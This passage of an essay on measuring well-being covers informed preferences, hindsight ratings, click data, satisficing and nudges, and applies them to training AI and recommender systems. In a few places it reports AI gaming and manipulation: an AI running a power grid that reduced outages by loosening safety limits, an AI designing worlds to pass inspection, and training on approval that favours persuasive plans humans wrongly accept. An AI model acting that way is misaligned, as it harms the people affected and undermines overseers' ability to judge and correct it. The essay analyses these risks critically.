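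Shemmer adds that Railton's adviser needs some standard for deciding what to want for his actual self. If the adviser wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, he may be unkind. Requiring him to be benevolent would rule this out, but benevolence means aiming at the other person's well-being, which his advice was supposed to define.

Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove a fully informed adviser impossible, and that her arguments don't undermine more modest accounts. One such account could be based on what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* also makes the good point that a theory of well-being doesn't have to rank every pair of lives. If a person's equally well-informed selves would disagree about two lives, the lives may be incomparable.

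Correcting many of the mistakes in the earlier cases doesn't require a fully informed standpoint. The ticket buyer needed to know one fee, and the woman ranking worlds needed to know about one genocide. For such mistakes, informed preferences are a good standard if someone can identify the missing facts, present them fairly and find out or predict how the person would respond. A prediction is also an estimate, so a developer who trained an AI on predicted informed preferences would have to worry about errors in them. The objections to using informed preferences are much stronger for decisions that change what a person values.

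### Later judgements

Someone who judges an outcome later has usually seen more of it, as with the hindsight ratings of chatbots' advice. The main objection is that the outcome may also have changed the judge. People adapt, as the dialysis patients did, and their tastes can change. Suppose a woman is deciding between life in the city and life in the country:

| | Rating of city life | Rating of country life |
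|---|---|---|
| After ten years in the city | 8 | 5 |
| After ten years in the country | 4 | 9 |

She will be glad of her choice whichever life she chooses, so later judgements of this kind can't help her decide. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* concludes that people should judge which of two lives is better by how a person feels about each while leading it, not by which she prefers. On this view, the woman should compare the 8 with the 9 and ignore the other two numbers. That helps only if she would use the scale in the same way whichever life she chose, which is the same assumption that made it hard to compare patients' ratings with those of healthy people.

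Using later approval as a target also gives people a reason to influence the values or expectations of whoever will be asked to approve. An employer whose bonus depends on how satisfied workers are after five years could raise satisfaction by improving their jobs or by persuading them to expect less from work. Later judgements are most useful when the consequences appear soon, the person's values have stayed much the same and nobody with a stake in the rating has had a chance to change those values.

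### Reports of experience

People can report how they feel without predicting or remembering anything, which avoids several of the errors described earlier. Their reports can also include problems that experts miss. An algorithm meant to detect knee pain usually learns from clinicians' judgements, and Kleinberg and colleagues cite research by Emma Pierson and others showing that clinicians more often overlook physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. The algorithm could instead learn from patients' own reports of pain, which don't depend on a clinician's judgement.

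Most theories also agree that how people feel matters. Lin (2014) argues in *Pluralism About Well-Being* that whenever a person feels a pleasure, her life is better in one respect at exactly that time, and that any theory must account for this. But Lin concludes that at least one other basic good doesn't depend on feeling pleasure.

Anyone who used experience as the only target would ignore such goods, and would prefer the mother's forged letters to a living son who never writes. Reports of experience are therefore most useful where people care mostly about how they feel, as with pain during a medical procedure. The reports also need to be honest, and a hospital paid for low pain scores has a reason to discourage patients from reporting high ones.

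### External outcomes

Time saved, deaths prevented and answers to mathematical problems seem to avoid these difficulties, because people can be wrong about them without changing them. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of baseball. The rulebook defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call strikes in an area more like a short, wide oval. A robot would copy the oval if it were trained on umpires' calls, but not if it used the rulebook's boundaries.

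Few goods have explicit rules for judging them. In medical imaging, for example, developers usually have to train on a doctor's diagnosis because nothing more objective is available. A city can count its parks but not its friendships or the meaning people find in their work. An institution that pursued only countable outcomes would neglect the rest, and the count can also become misleading, as when the AI running a power grid reduced outages by loosening the safety limits. External outcomes work well as a target when they are most of what people want, or when other people monitor what the count leaves out.

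### Estimates as evidence

Another approach is to treat people's estimates and choices as evidence about what is good for them, without trying to increase them. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to sonar. The time a sound takes to return is of little use to a submarine commander until someone converts it into a distance, using the physics of sound in water. Similarly, someone who wants to infer what people value from their behaviour needs to know how their minds produce that behaviour. The researchers call this an inversion problem.

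They imagine a "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner loves Doritos and can't stop eating them, so he has always bought only a few small bags. The pantry tracks how quickly they run out and orders larger bags. It predicts his behaviour correctly, but he now eats far more Doritos than he wants to. More data would only make the pantry better at predicting what he will eat.

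A calculation shows what the pantry is missing. Suppose a woman wants to see 30% of the posts on a social network, and clicks on 60% of those. She also clicks on 10% of the ordinary posts she would rather not see, and on 50% of the unwanted posts that make her angry:

| | Ordinary posts | Posts designed to anger people |
|---|---|---|
| Share she wants to see | 30% | 30% |
| Share she clicks on | 25% | 53% |
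| Chance that she wanted to see a post she clicked on | 72% | 34% |

A social network that ranks posts by predicted clicks will fill a user's screen with angry posts, even though she doesn't want them any more than other posts. If the network instead treated clicks as evidence of what she wants, it would give less weight to clicks on posts that people tend to click on without thinking.

An audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Kleinberg and colleagues describe, found that the news feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower for American users, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India, even after allowing for users' interest in the content. When asked directly, users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. The audit did not find this pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people decide more deliberately. Time pressure also seemed to increase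 bias in a laboratory experiment, which supports the explanation that the feed had learned from clicks people made without thinking.

This approach needs information that is closer to what people value than clicks are. A company could survey a small sample of users, learn how their considered answers relate to their clicks, and apply the result to everyone else. It could also compare quick responses with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end. Even the slowest responses may contain some bias. Estimating what people would choose without it takes a mathematical model of the bias, and psychologists have few models that are precise enough. But a partial correction can help. Searchers tend to stop at the first result that seems adequate, so results near the top get extra clicks whatever their quality. Search engines have improved their rankings by allowing for this.

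*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) contrasts philosophical theories on which satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well with the view that preferences only indicate what is good for people. On the second view, preferences are good evidence when people are trying to benefit themselves and know how.

The cabin example shows why it matters how the evidence arises. If the woman knew about the toxic lakes, an estimate of 10 would be excellent evidence that she should stay away, because ordinary cabins practically never score that high. If she had never heard of the lakes, she couldn't discover the danger by calculation.

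### Accepting a good enough option

Someone who doesn't know where her estimates fail can still use them less aggressively. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Suppose the woman looks at cabins in random order and books the first whose estimate reaches a level she chose in advance:

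| Lowest estimate she accepts | Cabins she looks at, on average | Chance that she books a toxic one | Average actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.04% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 59 | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 410 | 4% | −2.0 |
| 5 | 3,300 | 33% | −31 |

With a level of 2 or 3, she does slightly better than the 1.1 she could get by choosing the highest estimate from about 30 cabins. A very high level is dangerous again, because few ordinary cabins can meet it and she keeps looking until she finds a toxic one.

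She therefore needs to know roughly what a good ordinary cabin looks like, and to set her standard no higher than that. She also needs to see the options in an order that nobody has arranged. If an owner knows she will accept any estimate of 2, he can stage a bad cabin until it scores 2 and show it to her first. Satisficing protects people from their own wide searches, but offers little protection from an AI that designs a world to pass inspection. Even when her estimates are accurate, she will sometimes stop just before a much better cabin.

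### Overriding people's judgements

Correcting people's estimates raises the question of who may act on the correction. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler discuss a cafeteria director who knows that customers tend to choose whatever food is most prominent. She has to put something in front, so they argue that some paternalism is unavoidable. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, they advise such planners to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They describe a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

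Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, calls this approach behavioural welfare economics. Its followers try to recover and satisfy the preferences a person would have without errors. Sugden also counts Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel among its advocates. Their 2009 proposal begins with the cautious rule that option x is better for a person than option y if she never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is in front and an apple when the apple is in front, but never takes the stale sandwich. The rule ranks both the cake and the apple above the sandwich, but does not rank them against each other.

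Bernheim and Rangel then allow a planner to disregard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and are hit by traffic from the right. These visitors clearly did not want to be hit, but it is much less clear whether the planner may disregard the days when the customer took the cake.

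Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden argue that behavioural welfare economists treat each person as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this inner agent would reason, or why it would always reach a preference. It might find no reason to prefer either the apple or the cake. The customer's choice could then depend on the display even if she had full information and perfect self-control, without her making any mistake.

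Sugden adds an argument from psychology. People choosing a snack for the following week are more likely to pick an unhealthy, filling one if they are hungry when they choose, although their present hunger doesn't affect how hungry they will be then. Hunger draws their attention to how filling a chocolate bar is, and a planner who wanted to remove this influence would need to know how much attention each feature deserves. Giving every feature equal attention doesn't work, because the result depends on how the planner divides up the features. Suppose a chocolate bar scores 8 for taste and 3 for health, and an apple scores 5 for both. The chocolate has the higher average, 5.5 to 5. If the planner counts slimness as a separate feature and gives each snack the same score for it as for health, the apple has the higher average, 5 to about 4.7.

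Sugden would prefer economists to value people's opportunities to choose, whatever they then choose. Fumagalli defends informed preferences by setting a less demanding standard for them. He accepts that the criticisms cast doubt on what people would want with complete information and unlimited abilities, but thinks preferences can be informed enough to guide judgements of welfare even if they are somewhat incomplete or inconsistent.

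The critics are right that a planner can't assume everyone has a complete set of true preferences that could be recovered. Their argument is much weaker against correcting a mistake of fact, such as which way the traffic is coming from. Self-control falls in between. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose "more deliberately and consciously", and concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Sugden could ask why the deliberate choice should count for more. But the owner of the pantry had already decided to buy only small bags, and a planner can respect that decision without a theory about his inner self. It would be harder to justify restricting someone who had never shown any wish to eat less. Where people can still decide for themselves, a planner can often give them the missing information and let them choose.

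### What makes an approved plan bad

Even accurate information can mislead people if someone selects it for its effect on them. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, imagines an AI that doesn't deceive people in any ordinary sense, takes detailed feedback on its plans and leaves the final decision to humans. He argues that the humans could still approve a terrible plan, because true statements in the right order can persuade people of too many things, and training that rewards approval favours persuasive plans.

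Steiner thinks of human values as a set of concepts that help to describe how people act, make decisions, bargain with one another and reflect on themselves, not as a hidden essence of goodness that everyone might be missing. Approval of a plan is one kind of evidence about those values. Others include the preferences implied by people's behaviour, signs of enjoyment in the brain, healthy reflection, the outlook of a community and later approval. A plan can therefore be bad by many of these other standards even if people who have heard only true statements about it honestly approve of it now.

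King Midas approved of turning everything he touched into gold but forgot that he would need to eat. Steiner accepts that if a fault were obscure enough, it would not be a fault, so his account depends on mistakes that people could later recognise. He adds that some plans leave the important decisions until later, for instance by having an AI learn more and revise its own goals. People would then have to judge how it revises them. If the process would lead to the same goals from almost any starting point, it loses most of the information about what the AI's designers valued.

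Steiner's answer still requires judgement, because the standards can conflict and someone has to weigh them. A developer who combined them into one score would also create a new target for an AI to exploit. Requiring a plan to do well by several standards separately is still safer than relying on approval alone, provided that the standards fail for different reasons. If each of five independent checks passed one bad plan in ten, only one in 100,000 would pass all five. The protection would be much weaker if people's behaviour, reflection and later approval all depended on what the same AI had told them.
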